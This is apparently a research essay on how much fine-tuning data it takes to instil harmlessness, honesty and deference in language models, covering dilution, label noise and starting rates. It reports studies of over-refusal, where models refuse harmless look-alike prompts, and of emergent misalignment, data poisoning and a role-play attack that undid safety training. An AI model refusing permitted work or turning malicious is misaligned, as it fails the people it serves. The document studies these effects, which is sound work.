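| Training | Harmless replies on a hard private test | Average on general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 79.5% |
| DPO with 20,000 safety examples | 69.9% | 79.3% |
| DPO with 60,000 safety examples | 76.6% | 71.0% |
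| Modified DPO with 14,000 sorted safety examples | 90.8% | 80.4% |

In the third batch of results, simply tripling the safety data from 20,000 examples to 60,000 lowered scores on the general benchmarks by over eight points. Here too, count and share rose together, with safety data going from 7% of the mix to 19%. The sorted set looks much better, but Tan and colleagues changed the training method along with the data. Its advantage also depended on the test. On BeaverTails, a public set of safety prompts, the model trained on 60,000 examples gave harmless replies 98.2% of the time, and the one trained on 14,000 did so 97.1% of the time.

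The experiment by Guan and colleagues offers a rough way to separate them. They compared all 63,094 preference pairs with a filtered subset of 5,406, whose pairs each had one clearly safe response and one clearly unsafe response. A pair of two safe responses can teach a model little about preferring safety, even if the prompt is dangerous. If the filter kept all the useful pairs, they made up about 8.6% of the full set, and a random 10,000 pairs would include about 860 of them. We can then compare samples from the full and filtered sets that contain nearly the same number of useful pairs. Compliance here is the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled when the prompt also told it not to refuse.

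| Pairs from the full set | Useful pairs among them (estimate) | Compliance | Pairs from the filtered set | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 430 | 25.0% | 500 | 28.8% |
| 10,000 | 860 | 19.8% | 1,000 | 24.0% |
| 20,000 | 1,710 | 16.3% | 2,000 | 12.8% |
| 63,094 | 5,406 | 9.9% | 5,406 | 0.3% |

Before training, the model complied with 34.9% of requests. For the smaller training sets, the number of useful pairs predicts compliance after training quite well, even though the share of useful pairs differs by a factor of twelve. The gaps of about four points could be due to chance on a test of roughly 300 requests. For the largest sets, the number of useful pairs is no longer enough to predict compliance. The model trained only on useful pairs almost stopped complying, while the model trained on the same pairs mixed with many others still complied with one request in ten.

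This comparison is suggestive at best, because Guan and colleagues trained only one model for each of these sizes, training on the full sets involved about twelve times as many updates, and the filter may have removed some useful pairs. The pattern is still plausible, since a few relevant examples may have about the same effect in whichever set they appear, while near-perfect behaviour may require that other examples don't train the model against it.

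Ordinary examples can weaken a trained trait. Guan and colleagues took three models that they had trained for safety and fine-tuned them on 20,000 general instructions with no harmful purpose. Averaged over the models, the success rate of a role-play attack rose from 2.7% to 43.6%, though it reached 87% for the largest Qwen model and only 3% for a Llama model. The ordinary examples came after the safety training, and mixing the two would probably have done less damage, but a team still can't assume that filler has no effect.

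Research on data poisoning, in which someone plants bad examples in a training set, has found that the number of planted examples predicted their effect better than their share of the set did.

A team can test whether the number of trigger prompts or their share of the training set drives learning of its own traits by varying the two separately. It could train one model with 500 trigger prompts in 5,000 examples, another with 500 in 50,000, and a third with 5,000 in 50,000. The two models with 500 trigger prompts should end up alike if the number drives learning, and the two with 10% trigger prompts should end up alike if the share does. The larger sets also require ten times as many steps, so the team should repeat the smallest run with more passes to see whether steps alone make a difference.

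Until a team has done this, count seems the better first approximation for a rare trait, particularly at small doses. It is less reliable near the top of the scale, so dilution will probably matter more if a team sets its criterion at 99% than at 80%.

### Acting when the trait matters and refraining when it doesn't

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful requests, but a model that has learned harmlessness also answers requests that only look harmful, such as "How can I kill weeds?" A rare trait therefore has two learning curves, one for acting on the prompts that call for it and another for refraining on the rest. Overall accuracy doesn't show either curve. If 2% of prompts call for refusal, a model that never refuses will be right on 98% of all prompts.

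When a trait matters on only a few prompts, even a low rate of wrongly showing it on the others can produce many mistakes. If 200 of 10,000 prompts call for refusal, a model that refuses 95% of those and 1% of the rest will make 190 justified refusals and 98 unjustified ones, so about a third of its refusals will be mistakes. Honesty matters on most prompts, so at the same error rate needless corrections would be a smaller share of all corrections.

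Bianchi and colleagues found that their model with 2,000 safety examples was safer than the one with 500 but handled harmless questions worse. It responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 questions from XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. One was "Where can I shoot a photo?" Standard benchmarks did not reveal the problem because they contain few such questions. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones. At least nine out of ten training examples showed the model answering, but presumably most of the prompts were so obviously harmless that they taught the model nothing about where to stop refusing.

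Lu and colleagues doubted that the refusals in the data caused models to refuse harmless prompts, because their penalty method used only harmful replies to avoid, with no refusals, and still had this effect. When they plotted wrongful refusals against safety at different stages of training, the models fell along the same curve whether they had learned from safe replies or from penalties. This would make excessive caution look like an unavoidable result of making a model safe. Adding 3,335 harmless but toxic-looking prompts with helpful answers didn't solve the problem either. The model became less safe, and with a stronger penalty it sometimes answered in languages other than English.

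Refusal training can make models refuse harmless prompts too, and more recent work shows that the size of this effect varies a good deal. In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 1,800 general examples and 200 harmful requests paired with refusals. Llama-2-70B then answered only 64% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which are written to resemble harmful ones. It answered 96% when trained on the same number of examples with a short explanation written by GPT-4 at the start of each refusal. Both versions complied with none of the truly harmful prompts in XSTest. The explanations therefore changed the curve for refraining (not refusing harmless prompts) but barely changed the curve for acting (refusing harmful ones). They also made the examples longer, so the two versions were trained on different numbers of tokens.

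Si and colleagues also varied the share of refusals that came with explanations. When half had explanations, a smaller Llama model gave a muddled reply to a question about killing a Python process (ending a program), advising against it and then suggesting restarting the computer. When all of them had explanations, the model recommended the right command.

In July 2026, Merzouk and colleagues measured wrongful refusals on 1,000 harmless prompts that other researchers had selected because chat models tend to refuse them. The original Qwen3 model refused 53%. It refused 66% after training on the 66 personality statements and 99% after standard training on harmful prompts. The two trained models complied with harmful requests at similarly low rates, so a test using only harmful requests would have made them look almost equally well trained.

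The effect of the same training data also varies by model. Guan and colleagues trained three models on the same 5,406 pairs and tested them on XSTest. Wrongful refusals rose from 48% to 69% for the smallest Qwen model and from 3% to 5% for the largest, but fell from 11% to 9% for a Llama model. A ranking of traits that includes refraining could therefore differ between models.

A criterion for comparing traits should cover both curves at the same point in training. The team might require the model to refuse at least 90% of harmful requests and at most 10% of harmless look-alikes. It can't measure the two doses separately and take the larger, because an untrained model that answers everything meets the second condition from the start and may stop meeting it later. The model may not meet both conditions at any dose. If the model in the running example refused half the look-alikes after 25,000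 examples, it had not yet learned harmlessness in any useful sense, and neither 25,000 nor 500 would be its dose to criterion.

Similarly, the team should test honesty on true statements that sound surprising as well as on false ones, because a model that doubts every statement will catch many of the false ones. For deference, the team could include a remark such as "I stopped the last run yesterday", which mentions stopping but doesn't ask the model to stop.

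### Making a common trait rare

A team can test its correction on a case where it already knows the answer. Honesty comes up often in the running example, but the team can make it rare by teaching it on only one topic, say medicine. It would train one model on a mix where 60% of the examples are medical lessons in honesty, and another on a mix where 2% are. Both mixes should use the same kind of lessons and filler, and the team should test both models on medical questions.

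Suppose the model trained on the concentrated mix reaches the criterion after 2,500 examples, of which 1,500 are relevant. If only the number of relevant examples matters, the model trained on the diluted mix should also need 1,500 of them, or 75,000 examples in total, and the two learning curves should coincide when plotted against relevant dose. If the diluted model needs 150,000 examples instead, dilution has doubled the number of relevant examples required. The 500 relevant examples for harmlessness would then be equivalent to about 250 at honesty's frequency, and the advantage of harmlessness would grow from 4 times to 8 times.

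The concentrated medical run is necessary because honesty on one topic may be easier to learn than honesty in general. If the team compared the diluted medical run directly with its original honesty run, which needed 2,000 relevant examples, an easier topic could hide how much dilution hinders learning.

The filler must also be free of honesty lessons on other topics. Guan and colleagues trained models on a single kind of harm, such as cybercrime or toxic language, and found that DPO often improved their safety on other kinds. Honesty lessons about history or tax law could spread to medicine in the same way. If they remained in the diluted mix, the model would reach the criterion early and the correction would wrongly seem to have failed.

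This control measures the effect of dilution on honesty, and harmlessness may respond differently. The team can check by running the reverse control, raising harmlessness triggers from 2% to 60% of the mix. Harmful prompts are easy to collect in bulk, so this run takes little effort, but the team would have to closely monitor how the model responds to the look-alikes. A model trained mostly on refusals may reach 90% on harmful requests very quickly because it has started to refuse nearly everything.

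## Matching label quality across traits

The team needed 500 relevant examples to train harmlessness and 2,000 to train honesty. These totals count wrongly labelled examples the same as correct ones, so honesty may have needed more only because its labels were less accurate.

### What random errors cost

In 1988, Angluin and Laird proposed a simple model of such mistakes, random classification noise. Every label has the same probability e of being wrong, regardless of the example and of the other labels, and e is below one half. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, restates their central argument. Take any rule for predicting labels, and let r be the share of examples on which it gives the wrong answer. The rule disagrees with a noisy label if the rule is wrong and the label right, or the other way round:

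Disagreement = r(1 − e) + e(1 − r) = e + r(1 − 2e)

If 25% of labels are wrong, a perfect rule differs from 25% of them, and a rule that is wrong on 10% of examples differs from 30%. The perfect rule still looks better, so learning remains possible, but the gap between the two rules has shrunk from ten points to five. Chance variation in a sample falls only with the square root of its size, so detecting a gap half as wide takes about four times as many examples. In general, if a fraction e of the labels is wrong, the number of examples needed grows as 1/(1 − 2e)².

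A labeller who is wrong 25% of the time is equivalent to one who knows the answer half the time and otherwise tosses a coin. For an error rate of e, the share of answers the labeller knows is 1 − 2e. The coin tosses carry no information and add variation that obscures the known answers, so the number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of this share.

The same square appears when n people label one example and the majority decides. Score each correct label +1 and each wrong one −1. If the labellers err independently, the total averages n(1 − 2e), and the majority can be wrong only if the total falls short of that average by at least n(1 − 2e). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on sums of independent quantities, puts the probability of falling short by t or more at no more than exp(−t²/2n) for scores like these. Substituting t = n(1 − 2e) gives

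Probability of a wrong majority ≤ exp(−n(1 − 2e)²/2)

To keep this bound below a fixed limit, n has to grow as 1/(1 − 2e)². *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (Heinecke and Reyzin, 2019) gives the same bound with an extra factor of 2 in front, which doesn't change the growth rate.

Some papers use 1/(1 − 2e) without the square. For example, *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026) gives the number of examples as roughly d/(ε(1 − 2e)). Here d describes how complex the candidate rules are, and ε is excess error against the noisy labels, meaning how much more often the rule disagrees with them than a perfect rule would. For the rule that is wrong on 10% of examples, this was only five percentage points. This excess error is always (1 − 2e) times the true error r, so replacing ε with r(1 − 2e) gives d/(r(1 − 2e)²), which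 agrees with the squared formula. A team comparing traits needs the squared formula because it wants to know how often the model is honest rather than how often it matches the labellers.

For the same reason, the test labels have to be much more accurate than the training labels. If 25% of the honesty test labels were wrong, a perfectly honest model would score 75%, and no amount of training would get it to a criterion of 90%.

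These bounds give a number of examples that is always enough, so a particular neural network might need fewer. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) allows a rough check. It describes networks trained to recognise handwritten digits from a mix of correctly and randomly labelled images. To reach 90% accuracy, a network needed 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 random labels for each (22,000 examples in total), and 10,000 when there were 50 (510,000 in total). The total rose 23-fold as the share of reliable labels fell from 1 in 11 to 1 in 51, a 4.6-fold drop whose square is 21.5. The match is surprisingly good, but a digit classifier trained mostly on random labels is very different from a language model with some wrong examples in its fine-tuning data.

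### From agreement to clean-equivalent dose

The team can't measure e directly unless it knows the right answers. What it can do is have two people label the same responses and count how often they agree. If both err independently at rate e, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the probability of agreement is

a = (1 − e)² + e²

Expanding this gives 2a − 1 = 1 − 4e + 4e², which is (1 − 2e)². The clean-equivalent dose, the number of error-free examples that would teach as much as n noisy ones, is therefore

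Clean-equivalent dose = n(1 − 2e)² = n(2a − 1)

Many studies report Cohen's kappa instead of raw agreement. Kappa is (a − c)/(1 − c), where c is the agreement two people would reach by chance if each used the labels in their usual proportions. When two labels are equally common, c is one half and kappa equals 2a − 1, so the clean-equivalent dose is n times kappa.

The conversion depends on several assumptions:

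- Every response has a right answer, and there are only two possible labels.
- The two labellers make their mistakes independently of each other.
- They err at the same rate, and the training labels come from people who err at that rate too.
- The rate is the same for every response, whether the response is good or bad.
- The rate is below one half. Labellers who were wrong 75% of the time would agree exactly as often as labellers who were wrong 25% of the time.
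- The number of examples needed really does grow as 1/(1 − 2e)² for the model and training method in use.
- If the team uses kappa, the two labels are about equally common.

The estimated value of a label depends heavily on the assumption of equal error rates. Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers agreed 63% of the time. If both groups erred equally often, each crowdworker label was worth 0.26 of a clean one. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers erred 37% of the time, and each of their labels was worth only 0.07. When one side of the comparison is reliable enough to serve as an answer key, the agreement rate a equals 1 − e, and the clean-equivalent dose of n labels is n(2a − 1)².

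Kappa can mislead badly when one label is rare. Suppose 2% of responses are harmful, and two labellers each independently mislabel 5% of the harmful responses and 5% of the harmless ones. They agree 90.5% of the time, so 2a − 1 is 0.81, but kappa is only 0.25. Comparisons between two responses avoid this problem if the team randomises which response comes first, because each position then wins about half the time.

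For the running example, suppose labellers are wrong about 5% of the harmlessness examples and 25% of the honesty examples:

| Trait | Relevant dose | Agreement between two labellers | Value of each example | Clean-equivalent dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 500 | 90.5% | 0.81 | 405 |
| Honesty | 2,000 | 62.5% | 0.25 | 500 |

Harmlessness looked 4 times easier to train when the team counted relevant examples, but now it looks only about 1.2 times easier. The team probably can't distinguish this from no difference. If it measured agreement about honesty on 200 responses, the 95% margin of error would be nearly seven points either way, and the clean-equivalent dose for honesty could be from about 230 to 770. Double-labelling 2,000 responses would narrow that range to 415 to 585. But the team would still be uncertain about how often harmlessness matters, and that uncertainty alone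 puts the clean-equivalent dose for harmlessness between about 260 and 630.

### How often labellers agree

Error rates of 25% may seem high for people who are trying to do a good job, but labellers in published studies often disagree.

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited the data that Bai and colleagues had released. They read conversations in which crowdworkers had chosen one response as the more harmless, and sorted them into acceptable, unhelpful and harmful. When they sorted 400 conversations a second time, kappa was 0.50, which implies raw agreement of about 70%, though the kappa doesn't fit the formula exactly because there were three categories. The totals barely changed, with 184 unhelpful conversations in one round and 183 in the other, even though many individual labels did, so stable totals are poor evidence that individual labels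 are reliable. One response said it would rather the Black Lives Matter movement were less confrontational, which one annotator considered harmful and another acceptable. The kappa measures agreement on the researchers' own categories, so it doesn't give the crowdworkers' error rate.

Agreement about which response is better overall is lower still. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual labels behind two preference datasets. Four people compared each pair of responses in MultiPref, and three to five people scored each response in HelpSteer2 from 1 to 5. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. This version of kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones, so neither figure can replace 2a − 1 in the formula. The researchers found diverging preferences in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, after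 setting aside cases where people had only slight preferences or saw a tie.

The same person also sometimes rates equivalent prompts differently. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a rewording of the same request. Across the pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

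These inconsistencies weren't symmetric. The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Part of the difference in ratings could be a ceiling effect, since someone who rates nearly everything above 90 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether the filtering would produce a better reward model. Still, a team would probably be wrong to assume that errors in these labels are symmetric.

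All these figures are for harm or overall preference, so a team shouldn't use them for honesty or deference. It has to double-label its own examples. For deference, both labellers need the same information about who gave which order, or their disagreements will partly reflect differences in what they knew.

### Errors that more data can't remove

Errors that many labellers share teach the model something false, instead of just slowing learning down as random errors do. Suppose a fifth of the honesty prompts involve a popular misconception, and labellers prefer the false answer on 80% of these and err on 11.25% of the rest. The overall error rate is still 25%, as in the running example, but two labellers agree 77.6% of the time instead of 62.5%, because they often share the misconception. The 2,000 honesty examples would then be worth 1,105 clean ones by the formula, instead of 500.

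The labels have become worse. A model that always learned the more common label would be wrong about every misconception, and its accuracy would never rise above 80%, however many examples the team added. It would therefore never reach a 90% criterion, and honesty would have no dose to criterion for the team to correct.

Diochnos also covers noise whose rate varies between examples, which is more realistic because some examples are harder to judge. Learning is still possible if the rate is below one half for every example, not just on average. Rolnick and colleagues found something similar when they biased the wrong labels towards particular digits. The networks performed well until one wrong label was nearly as common as the right one.

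Honesty labels are especially vulnerable to shared errors because a labeller in a hurry may reward whatever sounds true. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people's ratings of a response's correctness almost perfectly match their ratings of its overall quality. This may mean that people care a lot about correctness, or that they assume a well-written reply is correct, in which case training on their labels teaches a model to sound plausible.

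Harmlessness labels can have shared faults too. In the main part of their audit, Chehbouni and colleagues sorted about 4,200 conversations that crowdworkers had chosen as the more harmless option. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model declined or explained what was wrong with the request. In 44.5%, the model failed, for example by repeating the question, and 43.7% were harmful but presumably better than the alternative. The crowdworkers may have made the right choice every time, but a model that imitated their choices would often learn to misunderstand dangerous requests, which isn't what most people mean by harmlessness.

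Labellers can also disagree without either making a mistake. Zhang and colleagues examined samples of the contested pairs and found that factors such as length, format and ambiguous prompts influenced over 75% of the disagreements. Factual mistakes and other errors in the responses contributed to only 14% of the disagreements in the MultiPref sample and 24% in the HelpSteer2 sample. The formula for clean-equivalent dose, however, counts every disagreement as an error by one of the labellers. So the more people's values differ over a trait, the more the team will discount its examples and the easier the trait will appear to train.

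The team can separate error from disagreement by giving labellers some of the same responses again after a few weeks. Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator in another dataset who had rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, which can't be a difference in values between people. But labellers may remember their earlier answers, and someone who misreads a trait's definition the same way every time will pass the check.

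### What each remedy distorts

Having nine people label each honesty example would match the quality of the harmlessness labels. If each labeller is wrong 25% of the time, the majority is wrong 4.9% of the time. This would take 18,000 labels for 2,000 examples. If good prompts are easy to find, it is usually better to spend the money on new examples. By the formula, nine labels on nine different examples are worth 2.25 clean examples, while nine labels on one example are worth about 0.81.

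Heinecke and Reyzin reach a similar conclusion and suggest a cheaper procedure. Several people label a small set of examples, and those who agree most often with the majority are treated as the most accurate and label the rest. This should work well when errors are random. But if most people share a misconception, the procedure will exclude the few who answer correctly.

A team could instead keep only the clear cases, such as those where three labellers agree. With random errors at 25%, this would keep 44% of the honesty examples and reduce the error rate to 3.6%. In practice, people make more mistakes on hard cases, so the filter would mostly keep easy ones. The trait with more hard cases would gain the most from the filter, and the team would be comparing easy honesty examples with a nearly complete set of harmlessness examples. The filter also doesn't remove errors caused by misconceptions.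 In the example above, when three labellers agreed about a misconception, they would be wrong 98% of the time.

For honesty, the team can avoid relying on opinion by using questions with verifiable answers. This removes the reward for sounding right, but it narrows the trait to factual honesty. Most of harmlessness can't be checked this way, and for deference, a program could check little more than whether the model stopped when told to. If the team checks honesty with a program and harmlessness with people, any difference between the two traits may come from how they were checked.

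AI graders are cheap and can apply the same instructions to every trait. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) reported in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* that human annotators matched domain experts about 70% of the time, while a group of AI annotators did so about 64% of the time. If the experts were always right and each judgment had two possible outcomes, a human label was worth 0.16 of a clean one and an AI label 0.08, so a six-point drop in accuracy halved a label's value. Models have improved so much since then that these figures are a poor guide to current graders, but the graders' errors still have to be measured. Two runs of the same grader will agree almost every time, even when they are wrong, so a team that relied on this agreement would find that the formula treated nearly every label as clean. The team needs to compare the grader's labels with answers that people have carefully verified,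 separately for each trait.

Finally, the team can add errors to the more accurate labels. To raise the error rate for harmlessness from 5% to 25%, it would have to reverse about 22% of those labels at random, slightly more than 20% because some reversals correct existing mistakes. With equal error rates, the team could compare the two traits' relevant doses without converting anything. But the comparison would show which trait a model picks up more readily from bad labels, and the ranking might be different with good ones. The added errors would also be random, so they wouldn't reproduce any misconceptions in the honesty labels. And since some of the reversed labels would show the model complying with dangerous requests, the team should train such a model only for research.

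### Adding known noise as a control

Adding noise is more useful for testing the formula. The team would train several models on harmlessness data with known error rates and test them all on the same carefully checked test set. It should reverse labels in both directions, replacing some refusals with compliance, and replacing helpful answers with refusals for some harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

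The model needed 500 relevant examples at an error rate of 5%. If the number grows as 1/(1 − 2e)², it should need about 830 at 15% and 1,620 at 25%. If it needs only 900 at 25%, the number is growing as 1/(1 − 2e) instead. The team should then multiply each dose by 1 − 2e, which gives 450 for harmlessness and 1,000 for honesty. Harmlessness would then look 2.2 times easier than honesty, instead of 1.2 times.

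Training settings can affect this result. Rolnick and colleagues found that lower learning rates (smaller adjustments at each step) worked better on noisier data, and that larger batches helped because random errors partly cancel within a batch. If the team chose its settings for clean data and kept them throughout, it might overestimate the harm from noise. It should try a few learning rates at each noise level.

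The team could also test the conversion on honesty by having experts verify and correct several hundred honesty examples, then training a new model on them. If the errors were random and the formula holds, the model should reach the criterion after about 500 examples. If it needs 1,500, label noise explains much less of honesty's slow learning than the team thought.

Another version of the control imitates a misconception that labellers share. The team would reverse every harmlessness label on one topic, such as drugs, that accounts for a fifth of the prompts. With random errors, the learning curve should rise more slowly but still approach the top, whereas errors concentrated on one topic should make it level off near 80%, even with more data. If the honesty curve also levels off when the team tests the model against verified answers, the team should check whether the labellers made mistakes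 on the same prompts the model still gets wrong. If they did, the team needs to correct those labels before it reports any dose for honesty.

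## Allowing for what the pretrained model already does

After correcting for label noise, the team has 405 clean-equivalent examples for harmlessness and 500 for honesty. Suppose that before this training the model refused 20% of harmful requests and was honest on 60% of the prompts that call for honesty. To reach the 90% criterion, harmlessness had to rise by 70 percentage points and honesty by only 30.

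These two percentages are starting rates, meaning how often the model shows each trait on trigger prompts before the training under study. Headroom is the highest possible score minus the starting rate. If a perfect score is possible, the headroom is 80 points for harmlessness and 40 for honesty.

A trait close to what pretraining produced probably needs less training, because fine-tuning only has to make an existing behaviour more common. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "alignment prior" for the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviours that a base model (one with no training after pretraining) draws on when it plays a particular character. If that mix contains plenty of honest replies, a few examples may be enough to show the model which kind of reply to produce. Training has to supply many more examples of a behaviour that is almost absent from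 the mix, such as a machine accepting being switched off.

### Measuring how close the model is

The starting rate is the simplest measure. The team samples several replies to each trigger prompt and grades them with the same test it will use after training. It should look at the rate for each prompt as well as the average, because different patterns of behaviour can produce the same average. A model with an average refusal rate of 20% might refuse every harmful request 20% of the time, or it might refuse the most blatant fifth of requests and almost none of the others.

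The significance of a starting rate also depends on the test's format. Tice and colleagues gave models scenarios with two possible actions, and their ordinary base model chose the aligned action 55% of the time. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the model scored barely above chance. A starting rate of 55% on open questions would be much stronger evidence that a model already had the trait, because few random replies would count as honest or as a refusal.

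If the team tested the model with each specification in the prompt before training, it already has another measure of what the model can do. Suppose the model is honest on 60% of prompts by default and on 88% with the specification. Training then mostly has to make the model do by default what it can already do when given the specification.

The result depends on how much the prompt explains. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained models on documents about an invented shipping charter and then had them assign crews to voyages. Naming the charter in the prompt and reminding a 27-billion-parameter model to follow it made no significant difference to the model's choices. The model followed the charter more often only when the prompt listed the rules.

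The probability the model assigns to the training replies can reveal a leaning too weak to show up in samples. However, a long reply usually has a lower total probability than a short one, and an odd style lowers the probability of an honest answer. The team can reduce both problems by writing two replies to each prompt that differ only in the trait and comparing their probabilities.

Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, made a similar comparison by asking six chat models which of two tasks, one harmless and one harmful, they would prefer, and recording the probabilities of the two answer letters. The harmless letter was more probable on all 1,200 items, so counting choices would have given every model a perfect score. The margin still varied between pairs of tasks, and it helped predict the models' behaviour on a different test.

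For rare behaviours, it is often convenient to express the starting rate as a sampling cost in bits:

Sampling cost = −log₂(starting rate)

A starting rate of 25% corresponds to 2 bits and one of 0.1% to about 10. These are the base-2 logarithms of 4 and 1,000, the average numbers of samples needed to see each behaviour once. In the running example, harmlessness starts at 2.3 bits and honesty at 0.7. This measure matters most in reinforcement learning, where the scorer can reward a behaviour only after the model has produced it. It is less informative for common behaviours, since a rise from 90% to 99% lowers it by only 0.14 bits although it removes nine tenths of the failures.

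None of these measures shows whether the training prompts resemble the test prompts. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured this resemblance in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on narrow bad data, such as insecure code or dangerous medical advice, starts giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Before fine-tuning, Li and colleagues recorded the model's internal activations on the training data and on 822 test prompts. The closer a test prompt's activations were to the centre of the training data's, the more malicious the answer tended to be after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data. However, they grouped the prompts in bins of up to 20 and reported the best layer for each combination, which probably makes the relationship look stronger than it is for single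 prompts. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, that activations from before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores after it.

If the harmlessness training examples resemble their test more than the honesty examples resemble theirs, harmlessness will look easier to instil for a reason unrelated to its starting rate. The examples' format alone can have a large effect. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average.

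### A head start measured in data

An older approach expresses closeness as an amount of data. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained some models on Python code from scratch and fine-tuned others on it after pretraining on ordinary text. They then calculated how much additional Python a model trained from scratch would have needed to do as well as the pretrained one. They called this the effective data transferred, and when fine-tuning data were scarce it followed a simple formula:

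Effective data transferred = k × (fine-tuning data)^α × (parameters)^β

For the move from English text to Python, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. A model with 40 million parameters, fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, performed as if it had been trained on roughly a thousand times as much Python. Since α is well below 1, this multiplier shrinks as the fine-tuning set grows, falling by a factor of about 6.6 for each tenfold increase in data. With very large Python datasets, pretraining made the smallest models worse, which Hernandez and colleagues call ossification.

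*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) extends this work by varying the amount of pretraining data. It defines a transfer gap, which is roughly the most that any amount of pretraining data could help on a given task.

The idea is hard to apply to traits because a model trained from scratch on a few thousand honesty lessons couldn't write a sentence. A fair baseline would be a model with the same command of language but no leaning towards or away from honesty, which is hard to build. The formula also describes how well models predict code, so there is no reason to expect its exponents to hold for traits. Still, the formula suggests that a head start matters most when the dose is small, as it is for many traits.

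### Four ways to score a gain

Let p be the starting rate and q the rate after training. The table applies four common scores to the running example. To get the last column, the team divides each trait's clean-equivalent dose by its gain and compares the results.

| Score | Formula | Harmlessness, 20% to 90% | Honesty, 60% to 90% | How many times easier harmlessness looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | q − p | 70 points | 30 points | 2.9 |
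| Ratio | q / p | 4.5 (2.17 doublings) | 1.5 (0.58 doublings) | 4.6, counting doublings |
| Share of headroom closed | (q − p) / (1 − p) | 87.5% | 75% | 1.4 |
| Change in log-odds | ln(q / (1 − q)) − ln(p / (1 − p)) | 3.58 | 1.79 | 2.5 |

Counting percentage points assumes that an example adds the same number wherever the model starts. This can't hold near 100%, because a model at 95% can't gain another ten points.

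Using the ratio assumes that training multiplies the rate by a constant factor. That is plausible for very rare behaviours, where going from 0.1% to 0.2% may take about as much training as going from 1% to 2%. The ratio is misleading for common behaviours. Honesty, for example, starts at 60%, so its rate can rise at most 1.67-fold.

The share of headroom closed treats the model's existing successes as fixed and measures only how much training reduced its failures. The entomologist W. S. Abbott proposed the same correction for insecticide tests in 1925. Some insects die even without the poison, so he calculated the share killed among only those that would otherwise have lived. Education researchers use the same formula for normalised gain, which is how much a class learned during a course as a share of what it didn't know at the start. When the team divides a dose by this share, it assumes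 that each example closes an equal part of the original gap. If each example instead closes a constant fraction of the remaining gap, the team should divide by the number of times the failure rate halved. It halved three times for harmlessness (80% to 10%) and twice for honesty (40% to 10%), which makes harmlessness look 1.9 times easier to instil than honesty, instead of 1.4 times.

This score also depends on knowing the true ceiling. If errors in the honesty test limited even a perfect model to 92%, the rise from 60% to 90% would have closed 94% of the headroom, not 75%.

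The odds are the probability of showing the trait divided by the probability of not showing it, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm, which treats successes and failures symmetrically. Dividing a dose by a change in log-odds assumes that each example multiplies the odds by the same factor. This would be true if the model behaved as if it were weighing evidence about which of two characters to play, with each example being independent evidence of equal strength.

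To reach the criterion, the odds of harmless behaviour have to rise 36-fold, from 1:4 to 9:1, while the odds of honesty have to rise only 6-fold, from 3:2 to 9:1. Since 36 is 6 × 6, the rise for harmlessness is twice as large in log-odds, so harmlessness should need twice as many examples if the two traits are equally easy to learn. But it needed fewer examples than honesty. The team used 113 clean-equivalent examples per unit of log-odds for harmlessness and 279 for honesty, so harmlessness looks about 2.5 times easier to learn.

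In this example, harmlessness looks easier to train on every score because it improved more with fewer clean-equivalent examples. If it had needed 700, the scores would have disagreed: harmlessness would still have looked easier per point gained, but honesty would have looked easier by share of headroom. A team should therefore choose its score before seeing the results. The same choice arises for the seven traits that Jagadeesh and colleagues trained together.

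The figure of 2.5 is also uncertain because the doses are. If the clean-equivalent dose is between 260 and 630 for harmlessness and between 415 and 585 for honesty, harmlessness could look anywhere from 1.3 to 4.5 times easier to instil. Errors in the starting rates add a little more uncertainty. For a rate p measured on n independent prompts, the 95% margin of error in log-odds is about 1.96/√(np(1 − p)), which is 0.35 for harmlessness on 200 prompts. The margin becomes very large for very low rates. If the model never showed a trait in 200 trials, the trait's true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, so its log-odds could be any value below about −4.2.

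### Whether log-odds rise steadily with training

There is a good theoretical reason to doubt that every example adds the same amount to the log-odds. In supervised fine-tuning, an example changes the model most when the model gives the correct reply a low probability. Take the simplest possible case, where a single adjustable number sets the log-odds and each example raises it in proportion to the failure rate, 1 − p. The dose needed is then proportional to

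change in log-odds + change in odds

For harmlessness this is 3.58 + 8.75, or 12.3, and for honesty it is 1.79 + 7.5, or 9.3. Most of the dose for each trait would go to the last stretch before 90%, so the difference in starting rates would matter less, and harmlessness would look only 1.6 times easier.

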